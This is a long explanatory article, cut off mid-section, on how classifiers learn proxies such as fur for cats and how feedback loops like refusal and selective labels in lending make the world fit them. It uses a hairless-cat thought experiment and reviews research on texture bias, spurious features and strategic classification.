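# Classifiers that rely on proxies, and how their use can make the world fit them

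## What happens in the example of the hairless cat?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to a category, such as an email filter that sorts messages into "spam" and "not spam", or the software that finds the cats in a phone's photo library. Developers rarely write the rules for such a program by hand. They gather many examples that people have already labelled, called the training data, and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its labels match the human ones as often as possible. Because the procedure measures only whether the labels match, the program can reach the right label through a proxy, which is a feature, such as fur for cats, that usually goes with the category and that the classifier uses in its place.

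Proxies fail on unusual cases. Deployment can create a further problem, because people or institutions start to act on a classifier's output, and their actions can change the things it sorts. If the changed things are then used to evaluate the classifier or as new training data, the output influences the next round of input, forming a feedback loop. Through this loop, a classifier that fails on rare cases can help make those cases rarer, so its record improves although the program is no better. Computer scientists study the effect of deployed models on their own data under the name performative prediction. Sociologists had named a closely related effect by 1948.

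A thought experiment about a hairless cat puts the unreliable proxy and the feedback loop into one short story.

### The story

The clinics, registry and software in this story are imaginary. The cat is a Sphynx, a real breed with almost no visible coat.

A company trains a classifier to tell cats from everything else. Nearly all the cats in its training photos have fur, and the classifier relies on fur to identify them. In a town with 980 furred cats and 20 hairless Sphynxes, it accepts all the furred cats and rejects all the Sphynxes. Its average accuracy on the town's cats (the share of cases it labels correctly) is therefore 98 percent. The company thinks this is very good and sells the classifier.

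A Sphynx is an edge case for this classifier because it belongs to the category but lacks the proxy. Non-members that have the proxy, such as fur hats, are also edge cases.

The town's veterinary clinics buy the program for their front desks. A receptionist photographs each new patient, and if the program returns "cat", the system opens a feline record with the right vaccination schedule and drug doses. For a Sphynx it returns "not a cat", so no feline record opens. The receptionist can file the animal under "other species" and the vet can look up the doses by hand, but this takes time and can lead to mistakes. Then the breed registry adds the same check to its online form, and a Sphynx kitten can no longer get pedigree papers. The pet insurer requires either a feline record or a registration number, so the owner cannot insure her cat, even though it is healthy.

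Hairless cats become rare in the town, although nobody intends to get rid of them. Kittens without papers sell badly, and buyers hear about the difficulties at the clinic. One breeder retires and another switches to Persians. Ten years later the town still has 1,000 cats, but only 2 are Sphynxes. The program hasn't changed, but it now labels 998 of the cats correctly, so its average accuracy has risen from 98 to 99.8 percent.

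If a share *h* of cats is hairless, and the program gets every furred cat right and every hairless cat wrong, its average accuracy on cats is 1 − *h*. This average rises as *h* falls, even though the program still gets every hairless cat wrong in the tenth year, as it did in the first.

The company might even retrain the program on photographs from the clinics' feline records, believing that new data will correct its mistakes. But those records contain no Sphynxes, because the front-desk staff never opened a feline record for one.

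### An error of sorting and a change in the world

Two things go wrong in the story, and either can happen without the other. The program puts Sphynxes in the wrong category, and people who act on its labels reduce the number of Sphynxes.

Suppose the same program runs only in a phone's photo app. It leaves the Sphynx out of the album marked "cats", and the owner finds this funny. The program makes the same mistake as it did in the clinic, but here the mistake doesn't reduce the number of Sphynxes born the following year.

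Now suppose the program makes no mistakes and labels every Sphynx a hairless cat. An insurer worried about skin complaints uses the label to refuse cover, and breeders stop breeding them, as before. Hairless cats disappear from the town even though every label was correct. The program's accuracy is 100 percent both before and after, so the loss of the cats doesn't make it look more accurate.

The two faults together are worse than either alone, because the cats that disappear are the ones the program got wrong, and the evidence of its error disappears with them. The faults also need different repairs. More training photos of Sphynxes might fix the sorting, but they would not bring back a breeder who had already quit. A receptionist with the authority to overrule the software would protect the cats, but the program would still make the same mistakes.

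### Merton's bank and the traffic forecast

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the pattern its usual name in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He wrote that such a prophecy is at first "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior", and that this behaviour then makes the false idea true. His example is a run on the Last National Bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but one Wednesday depositors queue to withdraw their savings because they have heard a rumour that it is insolvent. The queue alarms others, and no bank can pay all its depositors at once, so by the end of Thursday the bank is insolvent.

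The chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) in *The Oxford Handbook of Analytical Sociology* calls the Last National Bank a fictitious parable and notes that Merton mainly applied the idea to racial discrimination. In Merton's account, white trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that Black workers broke strikes. Because they were excluded from the unions and from a large range of jobs, thousands of men had little to live on except the work employers offered during strikes. Many took it, and the unionists pointed to them as proof. As evidence that exclusion led to strikebreaking, Merton states, without figures, that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries whose unions had begun to admit Black members. This is the right kind of evidence because it shows what happened once people stopped acting on the belief.

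Merton also saw that such errors last because the prophet can cite the actual course of events as proof that he was right all along. He called the result a "reign of error". In the cat story, the company is the prophet and can cite the 99.8 percent figure as proof.

The general rule that cats have fur is self-fulfilling in this example, in that it becomes more accurate. It held for 98 percent of the town's cats at first and for 99.8 percent later. But the program's verdict that a particular Sphynx is "not a cat" is false on the day of the photograph and stays false for the rest of the animal's life. This differs from the bank example, in which the rumour was about one bank and that bank failed.

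Merton thought the pattern was unique to human affairs, since predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not alter its orbit. Cats don't react to predictions either, but predictions still affect cat numbers because people decide which cats to breed, and people react to what a registry or an insurer tells them.

His definition requires the belief to be false at the start. In a wider sense, a self-fulfilling prediction is any prediction that helps bring about the outcome it predicts, whether or not it was false at the start. A rumour about a bank that was already shaky would count.

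A prediction can also be self-defeating, meaning that it helps bring about an outcome that makes it false. Suppose a radio station forecasts an hour's delay on a bridge at five o'clock. The jam would form if nobody heard the forecast, but enough drivers hear it and take the tunnel that the bridge is clear at five. Merton mentions this type of prediction in a footnote, calling it a "suicidal prophecy", and sets it aside. The software's rejection of Sphynxes could have had a similar effect. If it had made them fashionable, breeders would have produced more of them and the program's accuracy would have dropped.

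The bridge and bank examples show a problem with grading predictions by comparing them with what happened afterwards. Under this method, the sound traffic forecast gets a low grade and the baseless rumour about the bank gets a high one.

### What is real in the story

Hairless cats would exist and be controversial even without software. *A COLQ Missense Mutation in Sphynx and Devon Rex Cats* (Abitbol, Hitte and colleagues, 2015) dates the first record of the Sphynx breed to Canada in 1966. Ordinary domestic shorthairs in Canada and the United States gave birth to the first hairless kittens, and breeders then enlarged the small stock by crossing it with other breeds, especially the curly-coated Devon Rex.

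The gene is *KRT71*, which carries the instructions for keratin 71, a protein that hair needs to form properly. A Sphynx does grow hair, mostly a fine down, but the hairs are weakly rooted and fall out easily. Langford Vets' *Devon Rex Coat* explains that the mutation is recessive, so a cat needs two copies, one from each parent, to be nearly hairless. A cat with a single copy can have a normal coat and still pass the mutation on, and two carriers will on average produce one hairless kitten in four. The mutation can therefore persist in furred cats after breeders stop breeding hairless ones, which is one reason the story ends with few hairless cats instead of none.

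A classifier that relies on fur would turn away other cats besides the Sphynx. *A Deletion in FOXN1 Is Associated with a Syndrome*, a genetic study of Birman cats, reports that the Donskoy and Peterbald breeds are hairless because of a different mutation, and that kittens born without hair have been recorded since 1924 in both pedigree and ordinary cats. None of the 13 hairless Birman kittens it describes from the 1980s lived beyond eight months, and post-mortems on a later group found no thymus, an organ that the immune system needs. A vet who sees a hairless kitten has to work out which condition it has, and a front-desk system that will not open a feline record makes that harder.

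A breed registry records parentage and decides which breeds it recognises. Cat associations also publish a standard for each breed, which judges use to assess cats at shows. *Cat-People* (Stone 2019), an ethnographic study of cat breeding and showing in the United Kingdom, reports estimates that pedigree cats make up 8 to 11 percent of the country's cats. A registry's refusal to recognise a breed would therefore not matter to the owners of roughly nine cats in ten, but it would greatly affect a breed that depends on deliberate mating, as the Sphynx does. Pedigrees also help medical research, which becomes harder when breeders leave the registry. Abitbol and colleagues used family records to trace Sphynx kittens with an inherited muscle disease back to Devon Rex ancestors. They found the responsible mutation in 3 of 81 healthy, unrelated Sphynxes, and a DNA test now helps breeders avoid pairing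 two carriers.

Human decisions partly shape the breeds that registries recognize. *Werewolf, There Wolf*, a genetic study of the sparsely coated lykoi breed, notes that associations around the world identify more than 50 cat breeds, of which geneticists have shown fewer than 30 to be distinct. Breeders created the lykoi by seeking out scattered cats with the same rare, patchy coat, and the study found six separate founding lineages among 16 possible founders. The imaginary registry does the reverse, but the lykoi makes it more plausible that such decisions can change how many cats of a given type there are.

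Even a real fall in the number of Sphynxes could have causes other than the classifier. International Cat Care, a welfare charity, says that nobody should breed hairless cats, because a cat needs its coat.

What researchers say about real image classifiers gives the sorting error some support, though less than such a neat example suggests. Robbins, a professor at the University of Richmond who studies visual perception, says in *AI's vision problem* that many vision systems would take a Sphynx for an elephant, because they often rely on surface texture where people rely on shape and context. Robbins offers this as an illustration and reports no test of it. There is firmer evidence that human labels can also rely on fur. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) examines ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to train and compare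 classifiers. The collection has a category "tiger cat", defined as a cat with a striped coat, and a category "tabby", defined as a cat with a grey or tawny coat mottled with black. The paper points out that these definitions overlap and that the photographs under "tiger cat" include a wild cat of another genus and an actual tiger. A Sphynx, which has almost no coat, fits neither definition.

A classifier can also rely on proxies other than fur. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) describes a method that alters one feature of a picture at a time and measures how much the classifier's answer changes. For one classifier that told cats from dogs, the features that mattered most were green eyes and vertical pupils, which are common in photographs of cats and rare in photographs of dogs. When the researchers replaced cat-like pupils with dog-like ones, the answer shifted towards "dog". Such a classifier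 might well recognize a Sphynx with its eyes open but fail to recognize a tabby with its eyes shut.

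## Why does a classifier learn fur instead of cat, and why does the error go unnoticed?

A classifier learns fur because a rule based on fur can have a lower training error than a rule closer to what people mean by "cat". Training is in effect a search for the rule with the lowest average error on the labelled photos.

### Two rules and 10,000 photos

Suppose the training data consist of 10,000 photos, half of cats and half of other things, and that 50 of the 5,000 cats are hairless. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the search covers only two rules. The fur rule labels a photo "cat" whenever it shows cat-like fur, and it misclassifies only the 50 hairless cats. The shape rule uses the outline of the head, ears and body. It misclassifies 2 percent of each group (furred cats, hairless cats and non-cats), because cats curl up or sit half under blankets and some small dogs have pointed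 ears.

| Group | Photos | Fur rule, correct | Shape rule, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cats | 5,000 | 5,000 (100%) | 4,900 (98%) |
| Furred cats | 4,950 | 4,950 (100%) | 4,851 (98%) |
| Hairless cats | 50 | 0 (0%) | 49 (98%) |
| All photos | 10,000 | 9,950 (99.5%) | 9,800 (98%) |

The fur rule makes 50 mistakes and the shape rule makes 200, so training selects the fur rule. A rule's average error is its error rate on each group multiplied by that group's share of the photos, summed over the groups. The fur rule misclassifies only the hairless cats, and all of them, so its average error equals their share of the photos, *p*, which here is 0.5 percent. The shape rule's average error is 2 percent whatever the mix of photos, so the fur rule wins whenever *p* is below 2 percent. The developers would need more than 200 hairless cats in their 10,000 photos, over four times as many as they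 have, before training favoured the shape rule.

Most classifiers are trained to minimise cross-entropy rather than the number of mistakes. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, averaged over the photos. A confident mistake raises it more than a hesitant one, so 50 confident mistakes can matter more than their number suggests. But because cross-entropy is an average, a group that makes up half a percent of the photos usually has little influence on it.

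A real network can also mix rules. It might use fur for most photos and learn something extra for the 50 exceptions. A large network can memorise those 50 photos, which would bring its training score to 100 percent, but it would still misclassify a Sphynx it hadn't seen before.

### What an average leaves out

Before release, developers normally check the program on a test set, which is a batch of labelled photos kept out of training. They often take these photos from the same collection as the training photos, so the mix of cases is the same. A test set of 1,000 photos would include about five hairless cats, and the fur rule would again score about 99.5 percent. Splitting the result by label wouldn't reveal much either, because the fur rule labels about 99 percent of the cats correctly.

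The developers can see the failure when they score hairless cats separately. Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the defined subgroup where it does worst. It is 0 percent for the fur rule and 98 percent for the shape rule, so it ranks the two rules in the opposite order from overall accuracy.

The same gap appears in real classifiers. Waterbirds is a collection of bird pictures in which researchers paired landbirds with land backgrounds and waterbirds with water. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary classifier on it and tested the classifier on matched and mismatched backgrounds. It recognised 95 percent of the landbirds on land and 77 percent of the waterbirds on water, but only 41 percent of the landbirds on water and 12.5 percent of the waterbirds on land. Its overall accuracy was 62.6 percent. If the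 test had contained only the usual pairings, the classifier would have scored between 77 and 95 percent, and nobody would have noticed that it was mostly recognising backgrounds.

Gowda and colleagues could calculate accuracy for waterbirds on land because the collection records the background of every picture. Most collections have no such record. A hidden subgroup is a set of cases that share a label with others but differ from them in a way that nobody recorded.

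The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described a medical example. A program that looked for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays did much better on patients who had a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, than on patients without one. Both sets of X-rays were labeled "pneumothorax", the medical name for a collapsed lung, so a single score combined them and could hide the difference. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients with collapsed lungs have drains, and the program finds 95 percent of those patients but only 40 percent of the other 200. Its overall score is 84 percent, but it does worst on the untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most because patients with drains already have one.

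The drain is an awkward proxy because doctors insert it in response to a diagnosis, so a program that relies on it is partly detecting what a doctor has already decided.

### Shortcuts in ordinary photographs

Researchers call this pattern shortcut learning, in which a model gets the right answers in training by using a feature that fails when conditions change. They call the link between such a feature and the label a spurious correlation. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) mentions two examples. A pneumonia detector worked poorly at new hospitals because it had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and another classifier failed to recognise a cow on a beach because there was no grass.

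Their own study looked for shortcuts in ImageNet, the photo collection whose "tabby" and "tiger cat" categories depend on the coat. They distinguish three stages. A bird feeder is a correlated feature for "hummingbird" if it often appears with hummingbirds but can also appear without them. It becomes a spurious feature when the classifier starts to use it as evidence of a hummingbird. It becomes harmful when a feeder with no bird is enough to get the label "hummingbird". Only the last stage is necessarily a fault, since people also use context to become more confident about what they see.

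To find harmful spurious features, Neuhaus and colleagues took a trained classifier and identified the main ways its representations of the training photos varied within each category. For each kind of variation, they started from a plain grey image and generated a picture that exaggerated it. A person then looked at ten of these pictures per category, beside the photos that showed each feature most strongly, and marked the features where the main object did not belong to the category. This took about 45 seconds per category, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained across 233 categories.

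The bird feeder was one of them. It was fully visible in about 15 percent of the hummingbird training photos and partly visible in another 15 percent. The researchers then collected web photos of feeders without hummingbirds, and four different ImageNet classifiers labelled them "hummingbird". Some of these photos showed bees on the feeder, and ImageNet has a category for bees, but the feeder had more influence on the label.

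A classifier that labels a feeder with no bird at it "hummingbird" is making the same kind of error as one that labels a fur hat "cat". The error barely lowers the test score, because hummingbird feeders appear in ImageNet's training photos only in pictures of hummingbirds, and a test set from the same source will seldom include a feeder without one. It starts to matter when someone uses the classifier in a garden, where a feeder may have no bird at it.

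### Do image classifiers prefer texture to shape?

Fur is a texture, a fine pattern that repeats across a surface. For several years, many researchers believed that image classifiers generally relied on texture more than on other features. If they do, the cat example is close to how classifiers really fail.

The belief that image classifiers rely on texture comes largely from one experiment. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) tested convolutional neural networks, a common type of image classifier that builds its answer from small overlapping patches of the picture. Geirhos told Quanta Magazine (*Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*) that he and his colleagues suspected texture because adding noise to a picture breaks up the fine local structure very quickly, while the object's shape stays more or less readable for a long time.

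Software that repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another produced an image with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People see a cat. ResNet-50, a standard network, assigned 63.9 percent of its confidence to "Indian elephant", 26.4 percent to "indri", a kind of lemur, and 9.6 percent to "black swan", leaving almost nothing for any kind of cat.

The full test, called the cue-conflict test, has 1,280 such images in 16 categories, made from 160 pictures that supplied shapes and 48 that supplied textures. A network's shape bias is *n*<sub>s</sub> / (*n*<sub>s</sub> + *n*<sub>t</sub>), where *n*<sub>s</sub> is the number of times it named the shape's category and *n*<sub>t</sub> is the number of times it named the texture's. Adults score about 0.96, while most networks score between 0.2 and 0.4.

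Geirhos and Michaelis also trained the same ResNet-50 design on photos repainted so that the surface pattern no longer matched the object, and this time it learned to use shape. The network had been able to use shape before, but ordinary photos didn't require it to, much as the 10,000 cat photos don't favor the shape rule.

#### Problems with the test

Recent studies have found faults in the images, the scoring and the comparison with people. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the repainting covered the background as well as the object, so most images contained more of the texture's category than of the shape's. The repainted surfaces also kept colours and pieces of outline from the object that supplied the texture. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards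 shape.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that many of the images are hard for anyone to interpret. People asked to name the textures agreed poorly, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also object to the formula for shape bias, because it gives the same score of 0.8 to a network that identifies 8 percent of the shapes and 2 percent of the textures and to one that identifies 80 percent and 20 percent, although the second is far better at both. In addition, the test counts only answers from its own short list of categories. When convolutional networks could choose from every ImageNet label, they named the right shape in just 4 percent of the images and the right texture in 21 percent, so they recognised neither in most of the images.

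#### Taking one cue away at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with a simpler procedure. They weakened one type of information in ordinary photos and measured how much accuracy remained. To weaken texture, they smoothed fine detail but kept the edges. To weaken overall shape, they cut each photo into a grid of nine pieces and shuffled them. Shuffling 36 smaller pieces also destroyed local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted the photos into 16 categories.

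A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 percent of its original accuracy without texture and 83 percent without overall shape, but only 28 percent without local shape. People kept 98, 97 and 76 percent. Cutting a photo into 36 pieces removes local shape but leaves most surface patterns intact within each piece, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have kept much more than 28 percent of its accuracy. A ResNet-50 with a more modern training procedure kept 62 percent without local shape. A network trained to match pictures with captions kept 76 percent, almost the same as people.

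This is good evidence against a strong preference for texture, but it has weaknesses. Smoothing leaves some texture behind, and shuffling adds artificial edges that may confuse a network for other reasons, as the paper acknowledges. Most of the photos also came from those that a ResNet-50 had labelled with the greatest confidence. Such photos probably contain several strong clues, so losing one matters little. A photo of a Sphynx may have fewer, so losing one could matter more.

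The results also depended on the kind of picture. Networks that the team trained on aerial photographs lost much of their accuracy without texture, perhaps because fields and residential areas look like textures from above. For most networks trained on medical images, removing colour reduced accuracy the most.

Kim and colleagues built a benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, with 6,000 pictures in 20 categories. Ten categories are easy to recognise by shape, such as clocks, and ten by texture, such as strawberries. Each picture presents one cue as cleanly as possible. They score the network on each picture by where the correct label falls in its full ranking of possible answers. First place earns 1, second place 1/2, and hundredth place 1/100. The average score for pictures of one cue is the network's sensitivity to that cue, and its preference for texture is its texture sensitivity divided by the sum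 of the two sensitivities. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old images and 0.49 on the new ones, which is almost evenly balanced between texture and shape.

The new benchmark measures how well a network can use each cue alone. A Sphynx combines a cat's shape with a hairless surface that suggests something other than a cat. A network could read both cues equally well and still classify by surface when they conflict.

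Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, relies on this distinction to defend the original claim. He trained small networks on pictures 28 pixels wide in which every square had a striped texture and every circle a dotted one, so either cue alone was enough for a perfect score. When he swapped the textures, the networks mostly classified by texture rather than shape. Kayyam blames the design of convolutional networks, which start from small patches, and argues that more data will not fix the problem. However, two non-convolutional designs in his experiment also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, which makes it harder to blame convolution. The result fits a simpler explanation, that training tends to settle on whichever sufficient cue is easier to extract, which in tiny pictures of stripes and dots is texture.

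#### Equal scores, different rules

Even a precise measure of shape bias is weak evidence of whether a network can recognise an object as a whole. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested this ability with pictures made of 16 square tiles. The same tiles form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another, so a network cannot use their texture to tell the animals apart. A network earns a point only if it labels both arrangements correctly, which would happen by chance less than 2 percent of the time.

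Among the 86 networks in the study, the score ranged from almost zero to nearly human. Networks that look interchangeable by their average accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos can score very differently on the anagrams. For example, two of the networks are vision transformers, which can compare distant parts of a picture directly. One learned from category labels and is right about 76.4 percent of the ordinary photos. The other learned from pictures paired with text and is right about 75.0 percent. On the anagrams, the first scored 23.6 percent and the second 77.8 percent.

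Doshi and colleagues also found that training a network on repainted photos, as Geirhos and Michaelis had done, raised its shape bias but had little or no effect on its anagram score. Such a network may have become worse at using texture without getting better at recognizing whole shapes.

#### Training can change the preference

Training can change the preference, where it exists. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated the way human eyesight matures. They trained networks first on blurred pictures with weak contrast and colour, then gradually improved the pictures along a curve based on human vision from birth to age 25. This raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.34 to as much as 0.90. A milder version raised it to 0.70 and improved ordinary accuracy from 63.0 to 65.0 percent. An intermediate version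 raised shape bias to 0.83 but lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

These figures come from the disputed cue-conflict images, so they need support from another test. Lu and colleagues provide some with a set of scenes whose elements together form a hidden shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 found the shape 8.7 percent of the time, while their most shape-based network found it 36.2 percent of the time, a large improvement that still left nearly two-thirds of the shapes undetected.

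Information from a language model can also help. Gowda and colleagues added it to the training of an image classifier, reasoning that a bare label such as "waterbird" doesn't describe what waterbirds have in common. Their better method for this problem raised accuracy on waterbirds over land from 12.5 to 20.2 percent. It helped more with a set of celebrity portraits in which nearly all the women in the training photos were blonde and nearly all the men were not. Accuracy on women with other hair colours rose from 27.7 to 53.8 percent. In both cases the classifier relied less on the shortcut, but the shortcut remained the main source of error.

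Together, these studies largely refute the claim that neural networks prefer texture by nature. Older convolutional networks did depend heavily on small local details, including surface texture, but the shape of small parts mattered more in ordinary photos. This agrees with the cat-and-dog classifier in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, which relied on eye colour and vertical pupils. A real classifier is therefore unlikely to use only fur. The general argument still applies, because relying on any local detail that most cats share, whether fur or pupils, can raise the average score and fail on a minority of cases.

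### Shortcuts in models that answer questions

Many newer systems are vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in words. Their developers train them on vast, varied collections of pictures and text, which might prevent the narrow shortcuts of a bird classifier. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts in these models, starting from the models' mistakes.

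OpenAI's GPT-4o incorrectly answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures from four existing tests. When asked which of these errors a spurious correlation might explain, GPT-4o selected 1,717, and human reviewers accepted 194 of those. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine, and the model says the weather is rainy.

The researchers then tested each proposed explanation for an error. For every remaining question, they generated ten pictures with the suspect feature and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. They kept a question only if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. This left 124 types of spurious correlation, each with one real picture and ten artificial ones, or 1,364 questions in total. In the largest group, the model described the most eye-catching object instead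 of the one in the question. In the next largest, it inferred something from an object that often appears with it, such as skiing from ski poles.

On the 124 real pictures, the best commercial model, Qwen-VL-Max, scored 37.1 percent and two freely available models scored 37.9 percent, all below the 40.7 percent expected from random guessing. Yang and colleagues built the set from questions that had already misled a strong model, so each question has a plausible wrong answer, and a model that tends to choose it will score below chance. The scores therefore don't show how often shortcuts cause errors in everyday use.

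The artificial pictures allow a fairer comparison, although the selection affects them too. OpenAI's o3 answered about 50 percent of the questions about them correctly, compared with about 85 percent of ordinary questions from the same four tests. All 15 models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the scores are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

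Prompting GPT-4o to list possible misleading features before answering raised its score on the real pictures from 16 to 42 percent. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on a small set of examples, helped much more. After fine-tuning on the artificial pictures, a small Qwen model improved from 35.2 to 78.4 percent on types of spurious correlation absent from that training, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2 to 67.2 percent.

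Yang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to use the whole scene, and that ordinary accuracy fell because it had partly depended on shortcuts. But the obvious answer was wrong in every fine-tuning example, so a model could instead have learned to avoid the obvious answer. This would also raise the score on new trick questions and lower it on ordinary ones, where the obvious answer is usually right. Fine-tuning on a mixture of trick and ordinary questions reduced both the gain and the loss, which is compatible with either explanation.

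Vision-language models of the same period also had trouble with plain shapes. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski, 2025) tested whether models could pick out which of three images had the same shape as a given one. When the matching shape had a new texture and orientation, every general-purpose model scored below 80 percent, while people scored close to 100. The best of these models improved from 79 to 91 percent when the shape was the outline of something familiar, such as a person or a chair. A small network trained only on this task made almost no errors, so the difficulty seems to lie in what the large models learned rather than in the task.

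### Has anyone tested hairless cats?

No published study appears to have measured how often current models fail to recognise a hairless cat. Robbins's remark that many vision systems would call a Sphynx an elephant closely resembles the 2018 picture of a cat in elephant skin, but that picture was an artificial composite. A Sphynx has its own bare skin and a cat's eyes, ears and whisker pads, and Burgert and colleagues found that this sort of small, local detail matters most.

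Some tests of breed recognition include the Sphynx. *Follow-Up Differential Descriptions* (2023) describes a method in which a language model writes short descriptions to help an image classifier separate categories it might confuse. One pair contrasts a German shorthaired dog, which has "a short and dense coat", with a Sphynx, which has "no coat or hair". The missing fur helps the classifier here because someone made "Sphynx" a separate category. We can infer little from this about a classifier that must choose between "cat" and "not a cat" after learning from photos in which almost every cat has fur.

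The labels can also make fur more important than it should be. An ImageNet classifier must look at the coat to separate "tabby" from "tiger cat". *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* shows a grey cat whose markings are hard to make out. Even a person would struggle to choose the correct label, although anyone can see that it is a cat. If developers later reuse such a classifier to detect cats in general, the coat, which was essential for the first task, becomes a proxy.

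Researchers could easily test this directly by photographing Sphynxes and furred cats in the same rooms and poses, asking each model to name the animal, and comparing the error rates. The wrong answers would also be informative, because Robbins predicts that a system guided by shape might mistake a Sphynx for a similarly shaped animal such as a tiger but would be unlikely to call it an elephant. Large models have probably been trained on many captioned web photos of Sphynxes, so they may have learned to recognize the breed. A Persian shaved for surgery would be a harder test, because few such photos exist and there is no breed name for how it looks.

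## By what routes does the world come to fit the classifier?

Acting on a classifier's labels can make the world, or the records of it, fit the classifier in five main ways. An institution can refuse the cases that the classifier rejects (refusal). People can change the features that the classifier uses (adaptation). The label can lead to treatment that alters how a case turns out (treatment). The institution can train the next version on records that the classifier's output has shaped (recording). Other people can build forms, machines and price lists around the cases that the classifier accepts (equipment).

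One decision can start several of these routes at once. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on performative prediction, divides feedback loops more finely, into six kinds. It separates, for example, a decision that changes a person from one that changes a single recorded feature, such as a credit score. The list doesn't include equipment, perhaps because equipment works through third parties who may never see the classifier's output.

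The evidence for the five routes is uneven. A few studies measure a change in the world, but many show only that a system excludes people, and some are simulations.

### Refusal

In the cat story, refusal first keeps Sphynxes out of the clinics' records and later makes them rare in the town. Outside the story, researchers have documented the missing records much better than any decline in the kinds of cases that are refused.

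Lending is the standard example. A lender uses a scorecard, a model that estimates how likely an applicant is to default (fail to repay). It lends to the applicants with the lowest estimated risk and later sees whether they repay, but it never learns whether the refused applicants would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which cases get a label. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) explains it with bail hearings, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss the court date only if the judge releases the defendant. When a lender refuses an applicant who would have repaid, it makes a mistake that leaves no record, as in the Sphynx example.

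Most of the data can be missing. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the 2012 records of LendingClub, an American company that arranged loans online. Of 390,644 applications, 53,367 led to loans, and 8,644 of those ended in default. Nobody knows how the other 337,277 would have turned out. They include 180,903 applications with credit scores below 660, none of which led to a loan. Worst-group accuracy can't be calculated for that group, because it has no outcomes to compare with predictions.

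A lender can find out how the people it would normally reject would repay by approving some applicants without scoring them. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain between 2013 and 2019, did this for 1,967 people. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) compares them with the 39,579 applicants whom Monedo accepted after scoring. In the scored group, 39 percent fell behind on their payments for at least three months in a row, compared with 66 percent in the unscored group.

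The scorecard was clearly keeping out many people who would not have paid, but also some who would have. Monedo had historically accepted between 20 and 40 percent of applicants. If the 66 percent figure holds for applicants in general and the 39 percent figure for those accepted, then between 73 and 84 percent of the refused applicants would have fallen behind, and the rest, roughly one in six to one in four, would have paid. Monedo's ordinary records include all of its mistaken approvals but none of these mistaken refusals.

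Kozodoi and colleagues also used a simulation to show how much missing records alone can make a model look better than it is. They generated 500 batches of artificial applicants and, after each batch, retrained a scorecard on the applicants it had accepted so far. When tested on accepted applicants, the scorecard seemed to approve a group with only 1.4 percent bad risks. On a representative sample, the figure was about 21 percent. The simulated population, including its mix of good and bad risks, stayed the same throughout, so the whole difference came from which records the researchers used for the test.

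Lenders often try to fill the gap by estimating what the refused applicants would have done, a practice called reject inference, but the estimates have to rest on the accepted applicants or on assumptions. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) returns to the records of a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and saw 169 defaults, and argues that these data can't determine the quantity the correction is meant to recover. It also reports a finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that, over repeated retraining, reject inference can raise accuracy while sharply lowering recall, the share of a category's true members that a model finds.

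Selective labels also weaken checks for discrimination. A lender that compares its error rates for two groups can compare only the people it accepted from each. According to *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), most methods for making classifiers fair could not handle selective labels.

These lending studies show that lenders exclude some applicants and that this can make a model look better than it is, but they don't show that refusals made reliable borrowers rarer. A refused applicant may borrow from someone else or do without, and none of these datasets records which.

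### Adaptation

A Sphynx owner who wants a feline record could buy her cat a fake-fur jacket for the photograph. If the record saves her £200 a year and the jacket costs £30, she has a good reason to buy it. If every Sphynx owner does the same, the program will label all the town's cats correctly, even though it still detects only fur.

Computer scientists call the study of such responses strategic classification, after a 2016 paper of that name by Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters. They treat classification as a game in which the institution announces its rule and each person then decides whether to change the features that the rule uses. A person with features *x* chooses the features *x*′ that maximise *f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′), where *f*(*x*′) is what the resulting label is worth to her and *c*(*x*, *x*′) is the cost of the change. For the Sphynx owner, buying the jacket is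 worth £200 − £30 = £170, and doing nothing is worth zero.

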